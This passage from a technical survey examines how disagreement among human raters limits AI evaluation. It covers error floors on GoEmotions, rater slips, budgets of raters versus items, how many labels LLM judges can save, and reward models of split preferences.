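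Entropy calculated from a few votes is too low for the same reason the smaller share is. With three raters, the measured entropy for the plant answer averages 0.58 bits instead of 0.88, because unanimous panels give an entropy of zero. The problem grows with the number of labels. If seven labels are equally likely, the entropy is 2.81 bits, but three votes can give at most 1.58. In Inoshita's simulations of this case, the average estimate was 1.5 bits too low. NSB, a Bayesian method designed for small samples, was still 0.79 bits too low.

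### GoEmotions and its many floors

Inoshita applied these methods to GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit comments labeled with emotions by an average of 3.41 raters each. Inoshita merged the 27 emotions and "neutral" into seven categories for the main analysis and into four for another.

The main results measure error against one randomly chosen rater's vote. Inoshita distinguishes this protocol from scoring against the panel's majority vote or, using cross-entropy, against the distribution of votes. Evaluators who mix the protocols, for example by comparing a classifier's error on majority votes with the floor for single votes, may find an error below the floor even though both numbers are correct.

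The GoEmotions analysis varies only the permitted labels, not the other conditions that fix the target (rater population, guidelines and context). Its estimates run from 0.258 to 0.391 with seven categories and from 0.227 to 0.328 with four. They are lower with four because more emotions are merged, and raters who chose different emotions within a merged category counted as agreeing. CIFAR-10H shows how much the context can matter.

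The choice of estimator makes a larger difference than the change from four categories to seven. With seven categories, the same votes give 0.258 using the raw vote shares and 0.391 using NSB, a difference of 13 percentage points. A third method, which uses all the comments together to estimate how often the population is divided when three votes match, gives 0.379.

Inoshita calculates the irreducible share of a classifier's error by dividing the floor by the error. The floor and the error must be measured with separate groups of raters. A program that repeats the majority verdict of three raters on the plant answer is wrong about those raters' own votes 21% of the time on average, but wrong about a fresh rater's vote 39% of the time. The floor, 30%, lies between the two. If an evaluator used the same votes for the floor and the score, chance splits among those votes would also affect both.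 Inoshita therefore estimates the floor from about half of each comment's raters and scores the classifier on the rest.

Splitting the votes in half leaves an even smaller panel for estimating the floor, with 2.3 raters per comment. The classifier, a publicly available model fine-tuned on GoEmotions, was wrong about 38.8% of the votes in the other half. The irreducible share of this error was 0.38 by the most cautious method, about 0.52 from raw vote shares, and between 0.90 and 1.03 by the Bayesian methods. Depending on the method, then, the classifier has a lot of room to improve or none. A true share can't exceed 1, so Inoshita treats values above 1 as a warning that the floor is too high, that test labels have leaked, or that the protocols don't match.

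The cautious method first removes estimated slips, which it models as random labels that each rater gives with a fixed probability. It estimates that probability from how often the rater departs from what the other votes predict. It then uses the remaining vote shares without correcting for the small panel. In a simulation with as many raters per comment as GoEmotions, the method estimated the floor at 0.216 when the true value was 0.373. It removed too much, estimating an average slip rate of 0.375 when the true rate was 0.212.

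Inoshita makes a claim only if it holds for the lowest estimate at both levels of detail, and the only claim that does is that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible. This claim seems safe, but it is probably too cautious for predicting single votes. The classifier's score includes the raters' slips, which no predictor can foresee, so the floor should include them too. An estimate from the raw vote shares does include them and should, if anything, give too low a floor. By that estimate, at least about half of the error is irreducible if the raters vote independently. None of this irreducible error would count against a classifier whose target was the expected human annotation.

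Another simulation suggests that the third method, which learns from all comments together, is the most accurate. Inoshita generated 100 datasets with a known floor of 0.261 and three raters per item. On average, estimates from raw vote shares were 0.072 too low, those from NSB were 0.064 too high, and those from the third method were off by 0.001. However, the simulated opinions came from the kind of distribution that the third method assumes. On the real data with four categories, its estimate didn't fall between the other two, and Inoshita doesn't rely on it there.

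The irreducible share also depends on the classifier. A worse classifier has a smaller share, because the error floor is divided by a larger total error. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, mispredicted 52.6% of the votes. Its cautious share was 0.285, and its share by the third method was 0.73. Shares also vary similarly between methods on datasets of offensive and ironic posts. For irony, one classifier's share was between 0.36 and 0.67.

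Inoshita also estimates a floor for each emotion separately, where the task is only to predict whether a rater will choose that emotion. The floor is 0.218 for "neutral" and 0.0033 for "grief". Inoshita attributes the low floor for "grief" partly to high agreement about rare emotions. But raters choose "grief" only about 0.3% of the time, so a program that never predicts it has about the same error as the floor. The low floor reflects how rarely raters choose "grief" and is little evidence of whether they agree on which comments express it.

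### Separating slips from stable opinions

Asking the same person twice is a more direct way to detect slips. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's primary label as the one the person would give most often if they could judge an item many times without remembering their earlier answers. Let $f$ be the probability that an answer differs from it. With two options, a rater's two answers disagree when exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-disagreement is

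$$r = 2f(1-f), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

Suppose 18% of raters change their verdict on the plant answer when they see it again. Then $f$ is 0.1, and the share of people whose primary label is "helpful" is (0.7 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2), or 75%. The floor for predicting a random person's primary label is therefore 0.25 instead of 0.30. If $f$ were 0.3, slips would explain all the disagreement.

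Gordon and colleagues applied this to a dataset of 1.8 million online comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, collected to train toxicity detectors. The dataset includes about 100,000 repeated ratings, but hardly any comment has more than two. They therefore grouped comments by how much raters disagreed and estimated one slip rate per group. In one group of contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies a slip rate of 18%. The average over the whole dataset was 12%.

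They then took an "oracle" that always gives the majority's answer and scored it against individual primary labels. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a program ranks a randomly chosen toxic case above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. The oracle scored 0.73, as did a real classifier that had scored 0.97 against majority labels.

The oracle sets an upper limit only on accuracy, though Gordon and colleagues call its results the highest possible. Suppose 40% of people find each comment in one half of a test set toxic, and 10% find each comment in the other half toxic. The oracle labels every comment "not toxic" and scores 0.50 on the ROC measure, while a program that ranks the first half above the second scores 0.70. In Gordon and colleagues' own results, the real classifier found 49.9% of the toxic labels, slightly more than the oracle's 49.4%.

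They checked the correction on 577 comments that at least one person had rated three or more times, taking that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction moved the oracle's measured accuracy 27% of the way towards the value calculated from those answers. The estimated slip rate was more accurate, at 0.112 compared with an observed 0.101.

For datasets without repeated ratings, Gordon and colleagues fit a model that predicts each rater's votes from those of similar raters, and treat its error rate as the slip rate. For web pages rated for adult content, repeated ratings gave a slip rate of 5%, while the model gave 23%. This gap casts doubt on their result for news articles rated for credibility, where a correction based on the model alone raised the oracle's accuracy from 49% to 63%.

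Repeated ratings can miss some rater errors. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which hides slips. Pooling raters who have different slip rates also makes the estimate too low. If half the raters never slip and the other half answer at random, the self-disagreement rate is 25% and the formula gives a slip rate of 15%, but the true average is 25%. A rater who misreads the instructions the same way both times appears to have a stable opinion.

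The method also counts it as a slip when a rater who finds both answers defensible switches between them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a fact-checker who judges an article differently the second time may have paid attention to different parts of it and might have accepted either verdict.

### Two raters per image

Datasets for object detection, where a program must draw a box around each object and name it, rarely have more than one rater per image. LVIS, which covers over a thousand kinds of object, has 5,000 images that two people annotated independently. In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) used these images to estimate an upper limit on performance by treating one person's boxes as the truth and the other's as predictions, swapping the roles at random, and calculating the usual score for detectors. Over 1,000 random subsets of the images,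 95% of the scores were between 62.6 and 67.5 out of 100. The best detector scored 66.8. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concluded that current models are already good enough for the task and are limited by the labels.

But their limit is only the agreement between two raters. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concede that a model could exceed it by following whichever labelling convention is most common, for example on whether a cupboard's box should include the drawer below. The detector also has an advantage because the score rewards higher confidence in the boxes that turn out to be right, whereas every human box received the same confidence.

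The range of 62.6 to 67.5 is also wider than the uncertainty in the raters' agreement with each other. Each subset contained only a tenth of the images, so its score varies about three times as much as a score for all 5,000 would. Correcting for this narrows the range to roughly 64.3 to 65.9, which would put the detector slightly above the raters' agreement.

On two specialised datasets, the best models scored so far below the estimated agreement between raters that disagreement between raters can't account for the gap. The best model scored 31 on chest X-rays, compared with agreement of 44 to 50, and 50 on page layouts, compared with 80 to 84.

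### Benchmarks with a single answer key

Tests of common sense usually list one "correct" answer per question and do not record how many people would have chosen it. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, collected these missing judgements for two such tests. People took one test in a laboratory. For the other, online workers judged whether each of 2,000 short statements, such as "He drinks milk", was plausible. Noise in the labels changed the estimated performance of people by almost 10% in some cases, and that of ChatGPT by more than 4%. Small differences between systems on such tests may therefore depend on whose labels were used as the answer key.

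These figures show how unstable a score is, but neither they nor the audit's measure of disagreement about particular questions gives a floor. Kejriwal and colleagues took the original version of that measure from a book by Daniel Kahneman and others on noise in human judgement. It is the standard deviation of the questions' average labels, and they point out that it can be large even when everyone agrees, because some statements are plausible and others aren't. In their replacement, they calculate the standard deviation of the labels for each question and then the standard deviation of those numbers. This is zero when everyone agrees, but also when people split evenly on every question.

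The answer key can also differ from what most people think. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) collected 5,000 judgements of how plausible the answers to 250 questions were. On more than 20% of the questions, the answer people rated most plausible was not the official one. Some of these mismatches may be due to chance, since each question had only about 20 judgements, split among its answers. A predictor that perfectly reproduced the expected human annotation would be marked wrong on the rest.

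On inspection, the mismatched questions had more ambiguous wording than the others, and more answers that didn't fit the question. Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues found similar faults, along with duplicated questions, in three tests of social reasoning (*Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*). When they removed the faulty questions, the models' scores often rose.

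## Calculations and simulations of the rating budget: more raters or more items

An evaluator who can pay for 900 ratings could buy one rating for each of 900 answers, or nine for each of 100. Larger panels give more reliable averages and less biased estimates of the error floor, but leave fewer items in the test. The best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to find out.

### One label per item

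Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that if an evaluator only wants to know which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate, one rater per item gives the best chance of picking the right one, given a sufficiently large budget. They take the correct label for an item to be the majority verdict of the whole rater population. For each item, the evaluator draws an odd number of raters at random and uses their majority vote as the test label. The evaluator picks the classifier that matches more of these labels.

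Let $q$ be the probability that a rater gives the correct label, and let the classifiers' accuracies be $p$ and $p+\epsilon$. If all errors are independent, the better classifier's expected lead on the test is $(2q-1)\epsilon$, so noisy labels shrink the true gap. Replacing one rater with the majority vote of three multiplies this lead by

$$1+2q(1-q),$$

which is at most 1.5. Spending the same ratings on three times as many items divides the random error in the lead by $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73, which is always the larger gain. Dorner and Hardt show that the same comparison favours single labels for panels of any size. Their full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of a misleading average falls as the sample grows. They conjecture that the result also holds for small budgets, and found no convincing exception in nearly five billion combinations of settings.

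The table applies their formula to the budget of 900, with classifiers that are 80% and 85% accurate and a 70–30 split of opinion on every item. The last column uses a normal approximation.

| Raters per item | Items | Majority vote correct | Expected lead (points) | Chance of picking the better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 70% | 2.0 | 87% |
| 3 | 300 | 78% | 2.8 | 82% |
| 5 | 180 | 84% | 3.4 | 80% |
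| 9 | 100 | 90% | 4.0 | 77% |

Single labels give the best ranking here, but the scores are far too low, at about 62% and 64% for the two classifiers. Resnick and colleagues prove more generally that scoring against a finite panel gives a biased estimate of the score against the truth. The evaluator could correct the scores by getting a second rating on a small sample of items. If two raters agree 58% of the time, $q$ is 0.7, and a score of 62% corresponds to an accuracy of (0.62 − 0.30)/0.40, or 80%. This correction assumes that raters are equally accurate on every item and that their errors are independent of the classifier's.

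Dorner and Hardt make exceptions for evaluators who need a precise accuracy figure and for cases where items are expensive. In the example, three raters per item do about as well as one if obtaining an item costs as much as a rating. If an item costs as much as ten ratings, perhaps because an expert has to write the question, the best panel has nine to eleven raters.

The theorem also assumes that raters are at least as accurate on the items only the better classifier gets right as on those only the worse one gets right. Suppose classifier A alone is right on 10% of items, where raters split 55–45, and classifier B alone is right on 5%, where they split 95–5. A is five points more accurate, but with single labels B is expected to lead by 3.5 points. A would take the lead only with panels of about 50 raters. Even then, B would match more individual raters, so an evaluator who scores against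 one rater at a time, as Resnick and colleagues do, would prefer it. The theorem further assumes that raters' accuracy doesn't vary much more among the items only the worse classifier gets right than among those only the better one gets right.

The theorem doesn't cover cases where the correct label is an external fact that most raters get wrong. If the target is whether the plant diagnosis is true, and 70% of people wrongly accept it, then $q$ is 0.30 and the expected lead is negative. On a test of such items, the worse classifier would tend to win, and larger panels would increase its lead.

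Evidence from real ratings also favours more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies with one rating per document to studies that used the same number of ratings to rate half as many documents twice. The single-rated studies ranked systems more consistently.

### Forest vs Tree

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It simulates a pool of human raters and two AI models. Model A's answers follow the same distribution as the human ratings, while model B's follow a slightly altered one, so A is better by construction. For each item, the simulator draws $K$ human ratings and $K$ answers from each model. It repeats the test many times and compares A's lead with the leads that arise when the two models' answers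 are shuffled together. The budget is large enough if A's lead is statistically significant.

Pandita and colleagues fitted the simulated opinions to real data: social media comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations rated for safety (DICES), texts rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries (D3code), and two sets of labels for tweets about jobs. They tried total budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings and up to 500 raters per item.

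They also compared four measures. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common answer matches the raters' most common answer. Total variation is the distance between the raters' answer shares and the model's. With yes-or-no ratings, it is the difference between the raters' and the model's shares of "helpful" answers. "Wins" counts the items on which one model is closer to the raters than the other. The fourth measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

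The table shows the smallest budgets that gave a significant result for accuracy and for total variation, at one setting of model B's error. Each number of raters is the one that gave the lowest p-value at that budget, so it is not a minimum requirement. The last column is the total variation budget divided by the number of raters.

| Dataset | Accuracy: budget | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: budget | Total variation: raters per item | Total variation: items |
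|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

For accuracy, one or two raters were best on every dataset except the one with 12 categories, which the theorem for yes-or-no labels doesn't cover. For total variation, large panels were best. Korn and Welty (2026) write in *Building better AI benchmarks*, their summary of the work for practitioners, that the usual one to five raters are often too few, that reliable results which reflect the range of opinion often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

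The results for accuracy and total variation differ because the two measure different things. Suppose one model calls the plant answer "helpful" 70% of the time, exactly as people do, and another always calls it "helpful". With one human rating and one model rating, the expected total variation distance from the raters is 0.42 for the first model and 0.30 for the second, so the wrong model looks better. The first model's distance falls to 0.28 with three of each, about 0.16 with ten and 0.05 with 100, while the second's stays at 0.30.

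However, an evaluator can compare forecasts of opinion without large panels. If each predictor outputs a probability and the evaluator uses squared error, the difference between two predictors' errors on an item is a linear function of the panel's average rating. The noise from individual votes then depends only on the total number of votes, however the evaluator divides them among items. The noise from variation between items still shrinks as the number of items grows, so one rating per item is best. *Forest vs Tree* needs large panels partly for measures such as total variation and partly because its simulated models give sampled answers instead of probabilities.

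Even for total variation, the advantage of large panels is less clear than the table suggests. In an illustration with 2,500 toxicity ratings, model A beat B in 86% of runs with one rater per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. Confidence intervals on the five datasets were narrowest with one to eight raters per item.

The very small number of items is a bigger concern. A test of eight comments can work in a simulation where B has the same kind of error throughout. Real models may differ on medical questions but not on recipes, and eight items could easily miss that difference. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore other kinds of error or check their results by collecting new ratings.

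They also treated the ratings of each item as independent of the others, although most raters judge many items. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had judged a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation preserved these batches, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 ratings to 2,500.

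One rater per item was still best for accuracy on the toxicity data, but the best number was 40 for DICES and up to 100 for D3code. This is consistent with Dorner and Hardt, whose classifiers give one fixed answer per item. In the follow-up, a model's answer is the most common of $K$ sampled answers, so a larger $K$ makes both the label and the model's answer less noisy. When opinion is almost evenly split, raising $K$ from one to three multiplies the lead by nearly 1.5 twice, once for the label and once for the model's answer. The combined factor of nearly 2.25 exceeds the 1.73 gained from three times as many items. On clearer items, a larger $K$ can also hide model B's mistakes, because its most common answer is usually still right.

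Evaluators do need several raters per item when they want each item's score to be reliable. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of AI models' creativity in drawing, aims for a reliability of at least 0.75 for each drawing's average rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching 0.75 takes $3(1-\rho_1)/\rho_1$ raters, rounded up, where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single rater. If $\rho_1$ is 0.25, that is nine raters. After a pilot with 30 drawings, *PainterBench* settled on 12 ratings per drawing to allow for uncertainty in the estimate of $\rho_1$.

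### How many human labels a judge can save

An evaluator can also get more from a rating budget by having an automatic judge rate thousands of answers and using a few human labels to correct its bias. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On 200 answers that people also check, the judge's pass rate is four percentage points higher than theirs, so the corrected pass rate is 76%. This method is called *prediction-powered inference*, and a refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative.

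Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculate how many human labels the judge can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, the judge can save at most a fraction $\rho^2$ of the labels, even with unlimited verdicts. They prove that no unbiased method can do better when verdicts are yes or no and the evaluator samples items at random. Their main theorem is that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is. In that case, 500 human labels with the judge are worth at most 1,000 without it.

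A judge can have high agreement with the truth and still be uninformative. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but it saves no labels because its verdicts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A judge that rejects all the wrong answers and an equal number of right ones also agrees 90% of the time, but it saves 44% of the labels. The saving for this second type of judge approaches 50% as the model's accuracy approaches 100%.

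The limit on the saving is even lower, at 11%, if the judge marks a yes-or-no test by comparing the model's answers with its own, and the model correctly answers every question the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong. Without human labels, the judge would rank such models in reverse order of accuracy, because it marks each extra correct answer as a mistake.

Dorner and colleagues also estimated the largest possible savings on real tests, using models from 2024 and earlier. The tests included MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the possible saving, to slightly more than half for Llama 3 70B, which was also weaker than its judge.

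These results don't rule out larger savings when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, since a judge may then be more accurate than the model it evaluates. The theorem also applies to human judges, such as crowd workers standing in for experts. If the crowd's majority vote is right no more often than the evaluated model, even unlimited crowd ratings can save at most half the expert labels.

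When the human labels are individual opinions, rater disagreement sets a separate limit on how many votes a judge can save. With a single-rater reliability of 0.25, even a judge that outputs the expected human annotation exactly can save at most a quarter of the votes needed to estimate a model's average approval rate. Collecting several votes per item doesn't increase the saving. An evaluator who already knew that the judge was unbiased would need no votes, but human ratings are needed to establish that.

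## Studies of human panels: rating helpfulness

Much of the data on helpfulness consists of choices between two answers to the same prompt. A reward model trained on these choices predicts that a rater will choose the answer with the higher score, but raters often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for Anthropic's 2022 data on helpful and harmless answers, compared with the 50% expected if raters chose at random.

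Newer datasets such as MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 record several votes per comparison. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a substantial fraction of these comparisons have split votes. Wang and colleagues report that HelpSteer3 raters disagree considerably even after careful filtering and with shared rating criteria.

### What 63% agreement implies

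Agreement between two raters is not the ceiling for a reward model, but it does restrict where the ceiling can be. If the agreement rate is $a$, the highest possible accuracy against single votes satisfies

$$a \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

If two raters agree on 63% of comparisons, the ceiling on matching a single rater's vote is between 63% and 75.5%. It is 75.5% if people split about 75–25 on every comparison, and 63% if they are unanimous on 26% of comparisons and evenly split on the rest. A reward model that matches 70% of single votes could already be at the ceiling, or it could have more than five points left to gain.

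This range applies only if both raters come from the same population. Suppose crowd workers make the choices and researchers check them. The two groups could agree 63% of the time even if the crowd workers were unanimous, and a perfect predictor would then match every crowd worker's vote.

A third vote on each comparison doesn't narrow the range. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one answer, two raters agree with probability $1-2p(1-p)$ and three with probability $1-3p(1-p)$. Both rates depend only on the average of $p(1-p)$ across comparisons, so either extreme would produce unanimous panels of three 44.5% of the time. With four votes, the extremes would produce unanimous panels 33% and 35% of the time, which are hard to tell apart. With ten votes, the rates would be 6% and 26%. To narrow the range with three votes per comparison, an evaluator therefore needs either a further assumption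 about how opinion varies or a good predictor. A predictor's accuracy on fresh votes, allowing for luck, is a lower bound on the ceiling.

Squared error is simpler, because agreement alone determines the floor. If a reward model predicts preference shares and the evaluator compares them with the shares among $k$ raters, the lowest possible error is

$$\frac{1-a}{2k}.$$

At 63% agreement this is 0.185 for single votes, 0.062 for three and 0.019 for ten. Against the whole population's shares it is zero.

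### Majority labels and preference shares

Fang and colleagues note that developers usually merge split votes into one majority label before training. This discards the difference between a 55–45 split and a 95–5 split and distorts the probabilities that a reward model learns. If 70% of people prefer answer A, the majority of a three-person panel will prefer it 78% of the time. A model that fits such labels perfectly learns 0.78 instead of 0.70, so it will seem overconfident when scored against preference shares.

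Training on the shares themselves avoids this bias. Most reward models turn scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A 70–30 split corresponds to a difference of 0.85, and a 95–5 split to 2.94. But a small difference can mean either that everyone finds the answers about equally good or that one group loves A and another loves B. Fang and colleagues try to separate these cases by giving each answer an average appeal $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which is large when raters differ widely about that answer.

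Choices between answers can't determine these numbers alone, because doubling every $r$ and every $s$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra yes-or-no labels per answer are enough, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Put the threshold for "acceptable" at 0 and the threshold for "good" at 1. If 84% of raters call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, its appeal has an average and a standard deviation of 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

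In Fang and colleagues' experiments, however, the extra labels came from other reward models or from language-model judges. Each answer got one overall score, which the researchers cut at two thresholds. These labels fix the scale but don't directly measure how much people disagree, which still has to be inferred from the votes. Fang and colleagues report better predictions than competing reward models on four datasets, including MultiPref and both HelpSteer sets.

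Bradley–Terry scores also have a limitation that more votes don't remove. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then 67% prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C, and 67% prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A predictor that treats each pair separately would match 67% of single votes. An evaluator could easily blame the raters for this shortfall, which comes from the form of the model.

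### The highest rating any answer can earn

Let $m(x,y)$ be the expected human annotation of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If the rated model knows nothing about the user, the highest average rating it can earn is the average over prompts of

$$\max_y \, m(x,y).$$

Suppose 60% of people accept only a short answer to a question and 40% accept only a long one. A model that always answers briefly passes 60% of the time. One that picks a length at random does worse, because its long answers pass only 40% of the time. A model with access to each user's preference could pass every time.

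If the model can correctly predict whether the user wants a short or a long answer 80% of the time, whichever the user wants, it passes 80% of the time by following its prediction. If its predictions are right less than 60% of the time, it should ignore them and keep its answers short. The model could also reply "Would you like a short answer or a long one?", but a rater who sees only that reply may mark it as unhelpful.

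Win rates have a different ceiling. When the model that knows which length each user wants competes against one that always answers briefly, the 60% of users who want a short answer see two equally good ones and choose at random, while the other 40% always choose the long answer. The better model wins 70% of the votes and can't win more unless its short answers are better than the other model's.

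The best answer can also depend on how the evaluator collects ratings. Suppose the 60% now rate the short answer 8 out of 10 and the long one 7, and the other 40% rate them 2 and 9. The short answer wins the vote by 60 to 40, but its average rating is 5.6, compared with 7.8 for the long one. The two methods disagree because a vote doesn't record how strongly people prefer an answer. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and others that when preferences depend on something the data don't record, such as who the rater is, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count. This ranking is based on how often each answer beats the alternatives, so it can differ from a ranking by average satisfaction.

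### When an average describes nobody

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that users' preferences form clusters, and that an averaged reward model falls between them and represents an "average user" who doesn't exist. Gârbacea illustrates the clusters with a diagram but doesn't measure them. Wang and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for clusters with a reward model that draws many possible scores for each answer. These scores form more separate peaks for answers that people disagree about more.

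A split vote alone can't show that raters fall into clusters. A 60–40 split in favor of a short answer could come from two groups with fixed preferences, or from people who would each choose the short answer six times in ten. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by following the same raters across several comparisons, because only raters with fixed preferences will keep choosing the same kind of answer.

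Even when preferences form clusters, averaging the ratings of an answer is different from averaging what people want. Suppose 60% of people want 50 words and 40% want 450, so the average preferred length is 210 words. If people accept only answers within 100 words of their ideal, nobody accepts a 210-word answer. A reward model that correctly predicts the expected annotation would give that answer a score of zero and a 50-word answer a higher score.

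The length the rated model should aim for depends on how quickly people's satisfaction falls as the length moves away from their ideal. If their ratings fall in proportion to the distance, 50 words still earns the highest average. If ratings fall with the square of the distance, so that small departures hardly matter but large ones matter a lot, the compromise of 210 words is best. Gârbacea predicts both outcomes, writing that averaged training partly satisfies everyone and also that it serves the majority at the minority's expense. Either can happen. A minority whose wishes the model ignores needs a different answer, while users who all get a compromise might be content with it.

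An answer can follow the majority preference on every feature and still not fully suit most people. If 60% of people want a direct answer, 60% want an informal one and 60% want one without technical detail, and these preferences are independent, an answer with all three features matches all the preferences of only 22% of people and none of the preferences of 6%.

### Aggregated and personalised targets

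The main argument for personalised targets is that many differences between users are not errors. Gârbacea points out that a student and an experienced programmer need different explanations of the same code, and that a patient and a doctor need different health information. Averaging across users hides these differences. The average also depends on who does the rating, and Gârbacea notes that preference datasets mostly represent English-speaking, Western and educated people.

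Gârbacea claims that personalisation helps users with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. This is true if the model always knows what the user wants. If it guesses correctly 80% of the time in the example of short and long answers, users who want a long answer go from never getting one to getting one 80% of the time, but the majority, who want a short answer, drop from 100% to 80%. On average, users get the length they want 80% of the time, up from 60%.

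There is also much less data about one person than about everyone. In the earlier example of beginners and experienced growers, the population's average approval rate predicts a person's own rate better than their votes on similar answers do, until they have cast five. A model can combine both sources, but a new user's first ratings should change its behaviour only a little.

Gârbacea cites gains of 15–30% for personalised models on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. Its tasks are ones where knowing the user helps, so the gains on ordinary requests could be smaller. She acknowledges that personalisation can trap people in filter bubbles, entrench their current values and make manipulation easier, and she proposes allowing it only within safety rules that apply to everyone.

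The case for an aggregated target is strongest when many people will receive the same answer, as on a public help page, or when an evaluator has to compare two models on the same test. An average approval rate correctly describes what share of people a model satisfies, even if it describes no individual. The evaluator can also report approval by group, to show whether a 60% average means every group is moderately satisfied or one group is never satisfied.

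### Raters who accept more than one verdict

The previous examples assume that each rater accepts only one answer or verdict. Guerdan and colleagues examine how rating indeterminacy affects the selection of an automatic judge when raters must choose a single verdict on the form. In their model, each rater has a set of verdicts they consider reasonable, and a forced choice reveals one of them.

Take the plant answer, which 70% of people call helpful when they have to choose. Suppose 40% accept only "helpful", 10% accept only "unhelpful" and 50% accept either. Of that 50%, 30 points go to "helpful" and 20 to "unhelpful", which produces the familiar 70–30 split. If $c$ is the share who choose "unhelpful" and $\beta$ is the proportion of the others who would also have accepted it, the total share who find "unhelpful" reasonable is

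$$c + \beta(1-c).$$

Here $c$ is 0.30 and $\beta$ is 0.43, so the total is 60%. The forced choices alone don't reveal this, because they would look the same if $\beta$ were zero.

An editor might want to review every answer that at least half of people could reasonably call unhelpful. Over repeated runs on one answer, Judge A accepts "helpful", "unhelpful" or both as reasonable in the same proportions as people do, but it always picks "unhelpful" when it accepts both and must choose one. Judge B never accepts both, and it calls the answer helpful in 70% of runs. B's forced choices match people's exactly, while A's differ by 30 points. The usual validation compares forced choices and would therefore select B, even though A would correctly send the answer to the editor and B would not.

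Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. They selected judges by different measures of agreement with human raters, then checked how well each selected judge filtered content or estimated how common a property was. Judges selected by standard methods performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using sets of reasonable verdicts.

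The researchers partly simulated the human side of this comparison because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They tried a range of values for people's $\beta$, based on the values they had measured in the judges. They also kept $\beta$ the same for all items in a task, although people are probably more willing to accept both verdicts on some items than on others. The results show that the usual method can select a poor judge, but how often it does so in practice depends on how real raters resolve forced choices.

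Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by adding a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option. Otherwise, Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters tick every verdict they find reasonable. They found that about 100 items rated both ways were enough to correct most of the bias in a larger set of forced choices. The two rating methods have different expected human annotations, 30% and 60% for "unhelpful" in the example. The minimum error is zero for each, but a judge that predicts one perfectly can still be wrong about the other.

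### Ratings without a settled preference

Anyone who uses a rating form, even one that allows several verdicts, assumes that raters have an opinion. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption in training from human feedback, which is that each choice is a noisy sample of the same stable preference probability, so enough choices will reveal it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this assumption often fails for questions about values.

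Studies of human panels rating helpfulness draw on survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call answers without an underlying opinion "non-attitudes". In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, people make different choices when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate.

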